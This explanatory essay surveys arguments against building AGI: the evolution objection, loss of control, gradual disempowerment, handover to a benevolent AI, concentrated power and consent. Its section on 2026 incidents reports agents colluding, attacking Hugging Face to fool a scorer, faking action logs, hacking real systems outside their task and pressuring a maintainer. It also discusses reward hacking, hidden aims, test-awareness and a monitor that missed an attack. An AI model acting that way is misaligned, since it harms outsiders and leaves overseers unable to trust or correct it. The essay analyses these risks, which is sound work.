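# Opposition to Building Artificial General Intelligence, and the Objection That It Obstructs Evolution

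## What AGI is and what it means to oppose it

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people can. Several of the world's largest technology companies are trying to build one. Some people think nobody should, or at least not yet, mostly because they fear that such a system would escape human control or leave people with little say over their own societies. One reply to them, the evolution objection, is that more capable intelligence is the next step in evolution and that humanity has no right to stand in its way. This reply does not address the risks. The novelist Samuel Butler was writing about machines as humanity's evolutionary heirs in 1863, and the AI researcher Richard Sutton defends a version of the idea today.

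### The basic terms

Much of the AI in ordinary life is narrow. A chess program beats every human at chess and can do nothing else, and software that finds tumours on scans cannot book appointments. An AGI would not be limited to one kind of task. In a single day, the same system could do a firm's accounts, draft a contract and learn to design knitting patterns, having never seen one before. A superintelligence would go further and be far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. It would outmatch everyone in fields such as science, law and military planning, as chess programs already outmatch grandmasters.

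Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behavior match what its developers or humanity intend. For example, someone who asks a digital assistant for the cheapest flight to Rome does not want an itinerary with two nights in an airport, or a ticket bought with a stranger's card. In *Keep the Future Human*, a book-length essay against building AGI, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) points out that "intend" can be read in two ways. An aligned system might obey its user, or it might serve humanity's interests even when the user objects. He also distinguishes a system that reliably behaves well from one that cares about what people want. He considers the second far harder to produce, because nobody can easily tell the two apart from outside.

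A halt is any deliberate stop to the development of AGI, whatever its length. The term covers both pauses, as when a city stops work on a bridge until engineers have checked the foundations, and bans, as when a city removes the bridge from its plans.

The definition of AGI is disputed. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of the field, applies the term to systems that perform at or above the human level in a wide variety of domains, including new ones. Aguirre's stricter definition requires top-expert performance on essentially all human cognitive tasks, which no single human achieves. He also mentions a commercial definition, reportedly from OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, under which AGI is whatever earns OpenAI $100 billion. The phrase "human level" is part of the problem, because people differ enormously in their ability at any given task, and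 an AI system can be far better than people at arithmetic but worse at something a child finds easy.

Aguirre gets around this by defining AGI as a system that combines autonomy, generality and intelligence. A chatbot that answers questions on any subject but takes no action without a person has generality and intelligence but too little autonomy to qualify. The choice of definition affects what opponents of AGI are opposing. In Aguirre's table of terms, the leading chatbots of early 2025 count as what some people call "weak" AGI, so "never build AGI" in that loose sense means opposing products that were already on sale when he wrote. The definition at the start of this section falls between that loose sense and Aguirre's strict one.

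### AI at the end of 2026

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes on tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. AI now speeds up its own development. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR assessment that capabilities at the AI company Anthropic were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the gain.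 OpenAI's charter commits it to building AGI "that benefits all of humanity", and Aguirre lists DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI as companies that also set out from the start to develop AGI.

A model with a 27-hour horizon cannot necessarily do every job that takes a person 27 hours, because the tasks behind the measure come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The tasks are self-contained, a computer can score them, and the human times are those of a capable newcomer to the project. Models do worse on messier work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the results useful. Within a year, though, METR's rating of the best models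 on this kind of work had gone from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar". Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six leading models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. After testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. So AGI, in the sense of a system that does nearly all intellectual work as well as people do, had not arrived by December 2026. If time horizons keep doubling at the current rate, there may not be much time left to decide whether to build it.

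### Four stances

People hold at least four positions on AGI, for different reasons, though those who argue about it tend to talk as if there were only two sides.

Some hold that humanity should never build AGI. They may think it is impossible in principle to control something more capable than its makers, or they may not want a world in which machines do all the important thinking. Others would wait until certain conditions are met. Aguirre is in this second group, although he talks of closing the gates to AGI. He accepts that humanity may one day build more powerful and independent systems, but only once it has the science and institutions to do so safely, and only if humanity as a whole deliberately decides to.

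Many supporters of AGI want it to help human beings, for example by curing diseases and taking over drudgery. The leading companies take this position publicly, and people who hold it often take the dangers seriously but believe they can manage them. A smaller group, the successionists, welcomes AI as humanity's successor. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, the AI researcher Hugo de Garis argues that the survival of one planet's inhabitants is irrelevant on a cosmic scale, and that AGIs, being more intelligent than humans in every way, would do better in their place.

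Two hypothetical cases show how these positions differ. If someone proved that AGI would leave humans much worse off, people who wanted it for its benefits to humans would lose their reason to build it and would have to join the opponents, while a successionist could accept the proof and still want to build it. If someone instead proved that AGI would be perfectly safe and obedient, those who were waiting for safety would drop their opposition, but some of those who say "never" would still oppose it.

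Only successionists, then, need the evolution objection. Someone who promises cures is making a claim about consequences for humans, which depends on the evidence for the cures and not on evolution. Not every successionist uses the objection either. The philosopher Eric Dietrich, also in Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey, argues that human extinction would not matter so long as machines carried on the good parts of humanity, because people often harm other species and have evolved to hurt one another too, through child abuse, sexism, rape and racism. That is close to the opposite of trusting evolution. In practice people do mix the positions, and a speaker may both promise medicine and appeal to cosmic destiny. The two appeals need separate answers, because refuting the appeal to destiny does not refute the promise of medicine.

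A person can oppose AGI without opposing AI in general, much as one can oppose the atomic bomb and still want radiotherapy. Aguirre argues for what he calls Tool AI, meaning systems that may be very capable but stay under human control because they lack the full combination of autonomy, generality and superhuman intelligence. His examples of existing narrow AI include AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, and he expects tools of this kind to transform medicine and science. It is harder to say which systems still count as tools, because general-purpose models gain autonomy by degrees. A coding assistant that needs approval for every step this year may work alone for a week next year.

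### Earlier refusals

Long before AGI looked near, some computer scientists argued that their field should refuse certain work. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements back into questions. People confided in it even though it understood nothing, and some psychiatrists saw it as a first step towards automated therapy, which appalled him. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he asked what computers ought not to do, however capable they became. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, had asked what a judge knows that nobody could tell a computer. Weizenbaum thought the question obscene. He believed that a judge or a therapist owes the other person an understanding that comes from having lived a human life, so a machine should not take either role even if it reached the same conclusions. He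 also opposed projects with irreversible side effects that nobody could foresee, unless they met a need that nothing else could meet.

Weizenbaum mainly opposed handing certain roles over to computers. He did not ask his colleagues to stop building them, and much of what he wanted to forbid concerns how people use a machine once they have it. Bill Joy, a co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, went further. He traced his unease to a 1998 conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to merge with robots. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) grouped robotics with genetic engineering and nanotechnology because the products of all three could copy themselves, so one robot could become many, whereas a bomb goes off only once. He also expected that knowledge alone would be enough to make them, without the rare materials and large plants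 that nuclear weapons need. He was troubled by a passage in Kurzweil's book about a society that drifts into such dependence on machines that switching them off would amount to suicide. He learned on the next page that it was written by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who had gravely injured a friend of his. Joy called Kaczynski criminally insane but still took the argument seriously.

He settled on relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge, after rejecting escape into space and defensive shields. His precedent was the unilateral American decision to give up biological weapons, which the 1972 and 1993 treaties on biological and chemical weapons extended to other states. He admitted that his own case was harder because companies wanted these technologies for profit, civilian and military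 uses were hard to separate, and inspectors would have to intrude on privacy and trade secrets on a scale nobody had tried. He did not oppose technology in general, and thought that rice with built-in vitamin A was probably a good thing.

*Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a reply published within weeks on a website for enthusiasts of radical technological change, dismissed relinquishment as unrealistic and Joy as ignorant of earlier work on the subject. However, a person can believe that relinquishment is right even if it is unrealistic.

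### The evolution objection, step by step

Joy had also run into the idea that the machines have nature behind them. He quotes the historian George Dyson, who declared himself on nature's side and then added: "But nature, I suspect, is on the side of the machines." He quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared humans to the marsupials of South America, which died out after a land bridge let in better-adapted mammals from the north. Both remarks are forecasts. Someone can believe every word of them and conclude that humanity had better not build the bridge. To get from the forecast to an objection against a halt takes a claim about value, and the argument then runs like this:

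1. Intelligence is evolving towards higher forms, and AGI is the next of them.
2. This process is good, or it has an authority that people ought to respect.
3. A halt to AGI would obstruct the process.
4. Therefore a halt would be wrong.

Premise 1 is a claim about history. A critic may deny that evolution has a direction, or may accept that there has been a trend but deny that a product companies design and sell is part of it. The argument also fails if "higher" shifts from meaning "more capable" in premise 1 to meaning "better" in premise 2.

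The argument's moral force comes from Premise 2, whose two halves need different replies. If the process is good because of what it produces, critics can fairly ask what it would produce this time, and whether AI successors would have whatever made intelligence worth having. If the process has authority regardless of what it produces, those questions are irrelevant, and the defender has to explain where the authority comes from.

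Premise 3 looks like the safest of the three, but it can also be challenged. The people who would refuse to build AGI are as much a product of evolution as the people who would build it, so a defender of the premise needs a reason to count building AGI as part of evolution and refusing to build it as interference. If AGI development can't be halted, as some believe, then opposing it obstructs nothing. And a ten-year pause would only delay a process that has run for billions of years, which is a weaker charge than obstruction.

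Even someone who accepts all three premises may reject the conclusion. Rivers are good and a dam obstructs them, but a town below a failing hillside may still be right to build one. If evolution is merely good, its value has to be weighed against other considerations, including the interests of people now alive, and a halt could still be justified. The conclusion follows without this weighing only if evolution overrides every other consideration.

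## The argument that AGI would escape human control

The most common reason for refusing to build AGI is that people might be unable to control it. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. This would happen, even without malice, if a very capable system pursued a goal slightly different from the one its makers intended and was in a position to achieve it.

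Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that people who write about losing control seldom define control first. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, humanity could lose control through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it. Most of the safety debate concerns the narrower case of AI systems that nobody can restrain.

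The best-known statement of the argument is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio shares much of their reasoning but draws a more cautious conclusion. He thinks nobody yet knows how to make an AGI behave as its developers intend, and that anyone who says there is nothing to worry about should have very strong evidence.

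### How the argument works

The first step in the argument is that developers can't be sure what aims an AI system acquires in training. Engineers choose how the system learns rather than writing its aims into it, and Bengio points out that what it learns is too complex and opaque for them to rule out hidden intentions. Roughly, training scores the system's behavior on many tasks and adjusts the numbers inside it to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Suppose a developer rewards a coding system whenever its programs pass an automatic check. The system might come to aim at writing programs that work, or at writing programs that pass the check. The developer can't tell which from the scores, because both aims lead to the same behavior until the system finds a way to interfere with the check. Something similar happened in human evolution. Natural selection favored ancestors who liked sweet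 food because sugar carried energy, but their descendants now buy diet drinks that provide almost no energy.

Bengio argues that giving the system safety rules as well as a goal might not keep it under control. The rules would presumably be written in ordinary language and would only approximate what people find unacceptable. If the system could easily reach its goal without violating any reading of the rules, there would be no problem. Otherwise, it would have to search for a way to satisfy both, and would probably find readings that follow the letter of the rules but defeat their purpose, as corporate lawyers do with legislation. Governments can amend laws when companies find loopholes, but Bengio doubts that people would get many chances to fix the rules for a system smarter than the best legal team.

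He also doubts that companies' desire for safe products will solve the problem. Drug companies sold thalidomide, and fossil fuel companies kept heating the climate, because their unsafe products were profitable. When the risks are very uncertain, developers can also easily persuade themselves that they will find a solution in time.

The second step is that a system with almost any aim would benefit from more resources and from not being stopped. Money and computing power help with most projects, and a system that has been switched off can't finish anything. So a system might try to gain power and avoid shutdown even though nobody trained it to do either. Bengio adds two other routes to self-preservation. A few successionists might build it in deliberately, or a system might seize the mechanism that rewards it and then need to keep control of that mechanism. People could come to harm simply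 because they were in the way. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an old line of Yudkowsky's that the AI neither hates nor loves you, but "you're made of atoms that it can use for something else".

The claim about "almost any aim" applies most strongly to systems with open-ended aims and long plans. A system that only aims to finish a spreadsheet this afternoon has little use for more resources, and a system whose main aim was to accept correction would have no reason to resist it. Some people also expect a smarter mind to have better values, in which case it might not want to harm anyone.

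The third step is that the more capable side would win a conflict. Bengio compares this to the European invasion of the Americas, where the side with much better technology brought catastrophe to the weaker side. He argues that bargains hold only while neither party can be confident of defeating the other, so people could not rely on a deal with a superintelligence. The first dangerous system would not need to be a superintelligence. A company with an AI system as good as the best human AI researchers could run hundreds of thousands of copies around the clock, and Bengio thinks they might get from AGI to superintelligence within months. A system that needed human labor would have a reason to keep people alive, but capable robots would remove that reason.

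Bengio answers two objections to this step. One is that AI systems only predict the next word and have no true intelligence or consciousness. He calls this a distraction, because the danger depends on what a system can do and what it is trying to do. The other is that if everyone had an AGI, the good ones would outnumber and defeat the bad ones. He responds that an AGI may behave badly even if its owner means well, and that outnumbering the bad ones may not help if they strike first with a weapon that is hard to defend against.

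The last step in the argument is that the first serious failure could be permanent. People normally make technology safe by studying what went wrong and building a better version. A system that had escaped control could stop them from doing this.

### The incidents of 2026

In 2026 AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The largest case began in July, when OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, and had accidentally made some of the tasks impossible. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that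 hosts AI models and data, mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and joined in anyway. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had also faked some record of their actions. These were small trials of a method for deceiving the scorer, and METR saw no sign that the agents had human readers in mind.

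This fits the first step of the argument well. OpenAI wanted the agents to exploit particular software flaws, but they pursued a passing score instead. It fits the second step less well. The agents did gather passwords and access that nobody had given them, because these were useful. But some of them volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own runs so that the others could learn how to cheat, which is hard to describe as self-preservation. METR did not investigate how the behavior arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Its investigators had only six days on OpenAI's premises and had to rely for much of the reading on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

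Anthropic's four cases each involved a single model working alone. Testers had told Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected, and the models broke into real companies' systems. In July Anthropic described the first three cases as closer to operational failures, since the models kept describing their targets as simulated. In September it withdrew that assessment because it now thought the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that allowed them to carry on, and had been reckless. It found no attempt to conceal anything and no goal beyond the assigned task. One model stopped when it realised its target was real, but in most reruns from earlier points it continued the attack.

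The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, looked more closely at whether a model in this position is simply mistaken. During an AISI test in July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

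Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its work, adding up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With about four of these, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every run they observed. When they also added a section that said "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A lack of information therefore doesn't fully explain the attacks. The researchers think the model was probably reasoning towards whatever conclusion would let it finish the task, though they say this is hard to establish.

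All these agents overstepped limits in pursuit of a task, but none showed a stable aim of taking power. They were also taking hacking tests, and Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to behave this way in ordinary use. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the incidents arose from different failures, but that in all of them nobody was monitoring the agents. A supporter of the control argument can answer that it requires only a system that pursues an aim without respecting limits, as these agents did, and not one that craves power. However, the agents' aims ended with the test, so it is still an inference that a more capable system would try to keep power permanently.

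### Whether developers can learn from mistakes

The main reply to the argument is that developers can improve alignment by trial and correction as systems grow, much as engineers made aircraft safe by learning from frequent early crashes. Some of the 2026 results support this. When Anthropic recreated one of its incidents in simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic also found that more alignment exercises during training reduced biased reasoning. UK AISI analyzed cheating on cybersecurity tests and saw no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more. It concluded that how developers train a model matters a good deal, which suggests that greater capability need not mean worse behavior.

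Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise:

| Developer | Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
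| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

Anthropic's models improved sharply after Mythos 5, but the researchers can't say how much of this is better alignment. The newer models were much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, and a model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently elsewhere. The rate for OpenAI's models rose with each generation. This is also hard to interpret, because GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have thought nobody could be harmed.

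Trial and correction also depends on noticing errors. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed how serious the problem was. Anthropic later tested a new kind of monitor that reads a model's reasoning, but it missed the Mythos 5 case because it treated the target as simulated, based on the model's reasoning.

Developers can fix a system's faults only while they survive its errors and can still change it. They could in 2026, when Hugging Face cut off the agents' access and Anthropic went on to train better models. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about the error after which nobody can do these things. Even if developers fix every fault in their current systems, they will have tested their methods only on systems too weak to take over, and those methods must then work the first time on a system that is strong enough. If that system has a hidden aim, it also has a reason to behave well until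 nobody can stop it.

How serious this is depends on how much the first system that could take over differs from earlier ones. If capability grows in small steps, developers will already have studied something very similar, and may have trustworthy older systems to help them watch the new one. If AI-run research produced a large jump within months, what they had learned from earlier systems would help them much less. At the current pace of progress, they also have little time to study each generation before the next arrives. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators of the OpenAI incident called it a major warning shot and possibly the last one. Nobody knows how large the gap will be, so past success at fixing AI systems is some reassurance but far from a guarantee.

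### What experts think the probability is

In one of the largest surveys of AI researchers, from 2023, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer among 1,321 researchers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. The question covered every way AI might cause such a catastrophe, including deliberate misuse, so the answers are not estimates of loss of control alone. They also predate the incidents of 2026.

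Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how the survey framed its questions, and reports the criticism that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, from the group that ran the survey, replies that four wordings produced similar results, with a median of 5% for three and 10% for the other. Bengio responds to the criticism about distraction by noting that nobody tells climate campaigners to keep quiet for the sake of action against child labor.

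Well-known individuals disagree far more than the medians suggest. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yudkowsky at above 95%, the safety researcher Paul Christiano at 46%, Bengio at 20% and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at 10 to 25%. Such lists are second-hand and mix different definitions of catastrophe. The same list puts the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton at 10 to 20%, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* puts him at 50%.

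Modest disagreements about each step can produce a spread this wide. Someone who thinks each of the four steps is 80% likely, given the ones before it, should put the whole argument at about 41%, while someone who gives each step 50% should put it at about 6%. Bengio compares the survey figures to economists' long-range forecasts, which deserve some trust but aren't enough on their own to decide policy. In Pascal's wager, an infinite stake makes even the tiniest probability decisive. Bengio rejects that comparison because 5% is not a tiny probability.

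## Objections to AGI that hold even if it can be controlled

Someone who is certain that AGI can be controlled may still have good reasons to oppose it. An AGI that did exactly what its owner asked could put most people out of work, let a government do without human soldiers, or transform the lives of billions of people who never agreed to it. Some of these objections get stronger if developers make AI obedient, because companies and governments would replace people with reliable systems sooner than with unreliable ones.

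### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over society without any AI system disobeying its instructions. They think economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more because these institutions can't run without people. In their view, this dependence is easy to overlook because it has held in every society so far.

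The economy depends on people both as workers and as customers. They earn wages and spend them on things they want, so firms make money by supplying those things. Consumer spending is about 70% of the American economy, and labor's share of national income has stayed near 60% for over a century. If AI systems did most of the work more cheaply, most wages would disappear, and firms would earn more by serving whoever then had the money, including other firms run by AI. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving and arithmetic, and workers moved to other jobs, but AI might also be able to do the jobs that displaced workers would move to. Even rising pay would not be reassuring, because in a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

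Governments depend on taxing their citizens' earnings, which gives them a reason to keep citizens educated and productive. This dependence has historically pushed states to extend political rights. If most tax revenue came from AI companies' profits instead, that reason would weaken. Rentier states, which are funded by oil or similar income, give some idea of what might follow. They tax their citizens little, the citizens take less part in politics, and the rulers can use the oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal.

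Governments also need people's cooperation. Even a dictator has to find soldiers and police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. Officials use their own judgment when they apply the law, and most people pay taxes and obey rules without anyone forcing them to. Automated weapons and surveillance would make a government less dependent on this cooperation, and might allow it to stop a protest before it began. Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to culture. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. Such an ideology could survive if AI systems spread it.

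People might notice what was happening and still struggle to stop it. A firm that insisted on human oversight would lose business to one that didn't, and states face similar pressure from rival states. Solving the problem in one part of society can also make it worse in another. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone a generous income, nobody would be poor, but everyone would depend on a state that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people are richer than today but have little say in anything important. They also describe a worse one, in which AI-run industries outbid people for land and energy until they can't afford necessities.

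Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this story leaves out resistance. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but ignore feedback that would slow it down, so in their account society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He expects people to organise against AI, and thinks that the mere anticipation of very advanced AI could cause major social conflict before it arrives. If he is right, a smooth decline is unlikely.

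Resistance probably works better early on, while employers still need workers and a general strike is a powerful threat. Jedlička's objection is therefore more convincing for the early stages of automation than for the late ones. The comparison with rentier states is not decisive either. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. States also support pensioners and disabled people who pay little tax, partly because they can vote and partly because other citizens care about them. Being needed is evidently not the only thing that protects people. But Norway still needs Norwegians to run it, and pensioners have working children, so neither case shows what would happen if a state needed hardly anyone.

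### Self-determination under a benevolent AI

Some people expect humans to lose control to AI and think this could turn out well. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a conversation with an employee of a large AI company who thought that once a superintelligence existed, the only possible future for humanity was to be ruled permanently by one, preferably one that was benevolent. He did not like the idea but preferred it to everyone dying. People in San Francisco call this "handover". Teslo quotes a version from the influential blogger Scott Alexander, who would let an AI that people had found to be fully aligned "choose its own direction for itself and for humanity".

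Teslo asks what democracy would mean in such a world, and when most of humanity would get to agree to it. She also doubts that anyone could prove an AI was benevolent enough. Her main objection would hold even if this were proven, because it rests on the premise that governing oneself is valuable apart from the quality of the decisions. An adult whose guardian always chose her job, home and friends well would still have lost something that mattered.

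A defender of handover can reply that most people already have very little control over their societies. One voter among a hundred million has almost no influence over how a country is run, and a benevolent AI might leave her freer in her private life than any government has. This reply is fair for individuals but weaker for whole populations, which can now remove a government or change a constitution. An AI that gave power back whenever people asked would largely meet Teslo's objection, but its control would not be permanent.

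People disagree about how many want a handover. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites an estimate by Teslo that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community supports it. Amodei has rejected the idea, but Williams argues that Amodei's writing and other Anthropic leaders' statements suggest otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks most AI companies and their leaders know that handover is deeply unwanted but have nothing better to offer. He knows of only one alternative that isn't at least as bad, which is not building superintelligence. The employee in Teslo's essay did not consider that alternative because he thought nobody could stop superintelligence any more. Handover looks attractive compared with extinction, but much less so compared with people continuing to govern themselves.

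### Concentrated power

Rulers have always needed other people to collect taxes, run power stations and guard prisons, and any of these people can refuse. An AGI that could do their jobs and always obeyed would remove this limit on rulers' power. Unlike gradual disempowerment, which could leave nobody in charge, this would leave somebody in charge whom other people could do little to stop.

If alignment means obedience, it makes this problem worse. A perfectly obedient robot army would carry out a massacre that human soldiers might refuse to commit. Developers could build systems that refuse immoral orders, but then they would be deciding which orders are immoral. The 2023 essay *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* suggests that bad rulers may have a technical advantage, because it could be easier to make an AI obey one person than respect everyone's interests.

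The argument also assumes that only a few people would control AGI. The cost of building it gives this assumption some support. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) points out that even top universities have a fraction of the computing resources of many corporations. In a March 2025 YouGov poll, 74% of Americans were concerned that AI would concentrate power in technology companies, and 37% were concerned that it could end the human race (Future of Life Institute, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI*, 2025).

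The difficulty remains even when developers have good intentions. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, discusses a plan that Alexander wants to keep as an option, in which the more responsible AI companies race ahead, build a very powerful system before anyone else, and use their lead to make it safer. Buterin sees little practical difference between this and an openly domineering plan to win the race. In both, a small group decides that it is the good side and must build the system first.

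One reply is that competition will spread AGI widely. The first comment under the 2023 essay argues that even if Google built an AGI that did only what Google wanted, another company could sell one that did what customers wanted, and customers would buy that. This reply works if no developer gets far enough ahead to shut the others out. But competition also puts a dangerous technology into many more hands, which raises Bengio's worry about weapons that are hard to defend against.

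Others reply that laws already restrain people who have enormous power. American presidents can order a nuclear strike, and they still leave office when they lose an election. But a president who refused to leave would still need thousands of people to cooperate, because nuclear weapons can't run a tax office or police a city. The objection to AGI is that it might do that work, so a president would no longer need those people.

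### Consent

*AGI deployment as an act of aggression* describes a short-sighted man who is drugged in an alley and given laser eye surgery while unconscious. Even if the surgery left him seeing better than ever, he would still have a complaint, because the surgeon risked his life and took away his choice. The essay argues that AGI developers do something similar to everyone on Earth, including people who have never heard of AI. It allows that a small enough risk and a large enough benefit could in principle outweigh this harm.

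The essay also argues that the complaint still applies if the AGI is safe, because an aligned AGI would spread its makers' values with great force. Some people object to abolishing work, and some object to abolishing death. In the essay's thought experiment, a developer must explain the plan to all eight billion people, one at a time, and each person has a gun and may shoot the developer to prevent it. The essay suggests that the developer would probably be dead before reaching the hundredth person.

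A commenter on the essay replies that the same argument would condemn industrialisation, which improved human life enormously even though nobody asked the world's farmers and weavers whether they wanted factories. The commenter values a society in which people may build and sell new technology as long as they obey the law, and worries that treating industrialisation as aggression would have led to bad policy.

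This reply works well against the demand that every affected person must agree. No major technology could meet that demand, and the essay itself accepts that the world can't hold a referendum on every invention. The reply works less well against the part about risk. A company that wants to build a chemical plant beside a town needs permission from an authority that answers to the residents, even if it doesn't need each resident's signature. If AGI carries a serious risk of killing people who gain nothing from the decision, it is hard to see why it should need less. If AGI can be controlled, though, most of that risk disappears, leaving a complaint about unwanted change. The comparison with industrialisation is much harder to answer in that case, but it isn't entirely comforting. Buterin notes that people outside Europe learned in the nineteenth century what it meant to face industrialised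 opponents without being industrialised themselves.

Opinion surveys come closest to showing what people would agree to. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five American polls from 2026, each with 1,000 to 2,200 respondents.

| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | January 23–26 | Is the use of AI moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 59% too quickly, 33% about right, 6% too slowly |
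| CBS News/YouGov | September 16–18 | What should US companies do about the speed of AI research and development? | 12% stop, 43% slow down, 37% keep the current pace, 7% speed up |
| Quinnipiac | September 24–27 | Should US companies stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace, or move faster? | 30% stop, 47% slow down, 14% keep the current pace, 5% move faster |
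| AP-NORC | September 24–28 | Is AI technology in the US developing too fast, not fast enough or about right? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% not fast enough |
| Economist/YouGov | October 2–5 | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 71% too quickly, 21% about right, 1% too slowly |

Support for stopping depends heavily on the question's wording. It was 12% in the CBS poll and 30% about a week later in the Quinnipiac poll, which asked about "powerful AI systems" and offered a stop only until someone could evaluate their safety. This suggests many people who would accept a halt want a safety check and don't object to AGI itself. Opinion also differs by party. In the CBS poll, 68% of Democrats and 41% of Republicans wanted companies to stop or slow down.

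Other polls dealt directly with systems more capable than people. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 registered voters by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette, which defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything. In that survey, 58% opposed companies building such AI, and 61% thought people would keep little or no control over it. In an October 2025 survey of 2,000 adults by the Future of Life Institute, 64% said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% wanted it developed as quickly as possible. For expert-level AI, 40% wanted to wait for proof of safety and 17% said it should never be developed. The institute campaigns for limits on AI and gave respondents a short description of the technology first, which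 may have influenced their answers.

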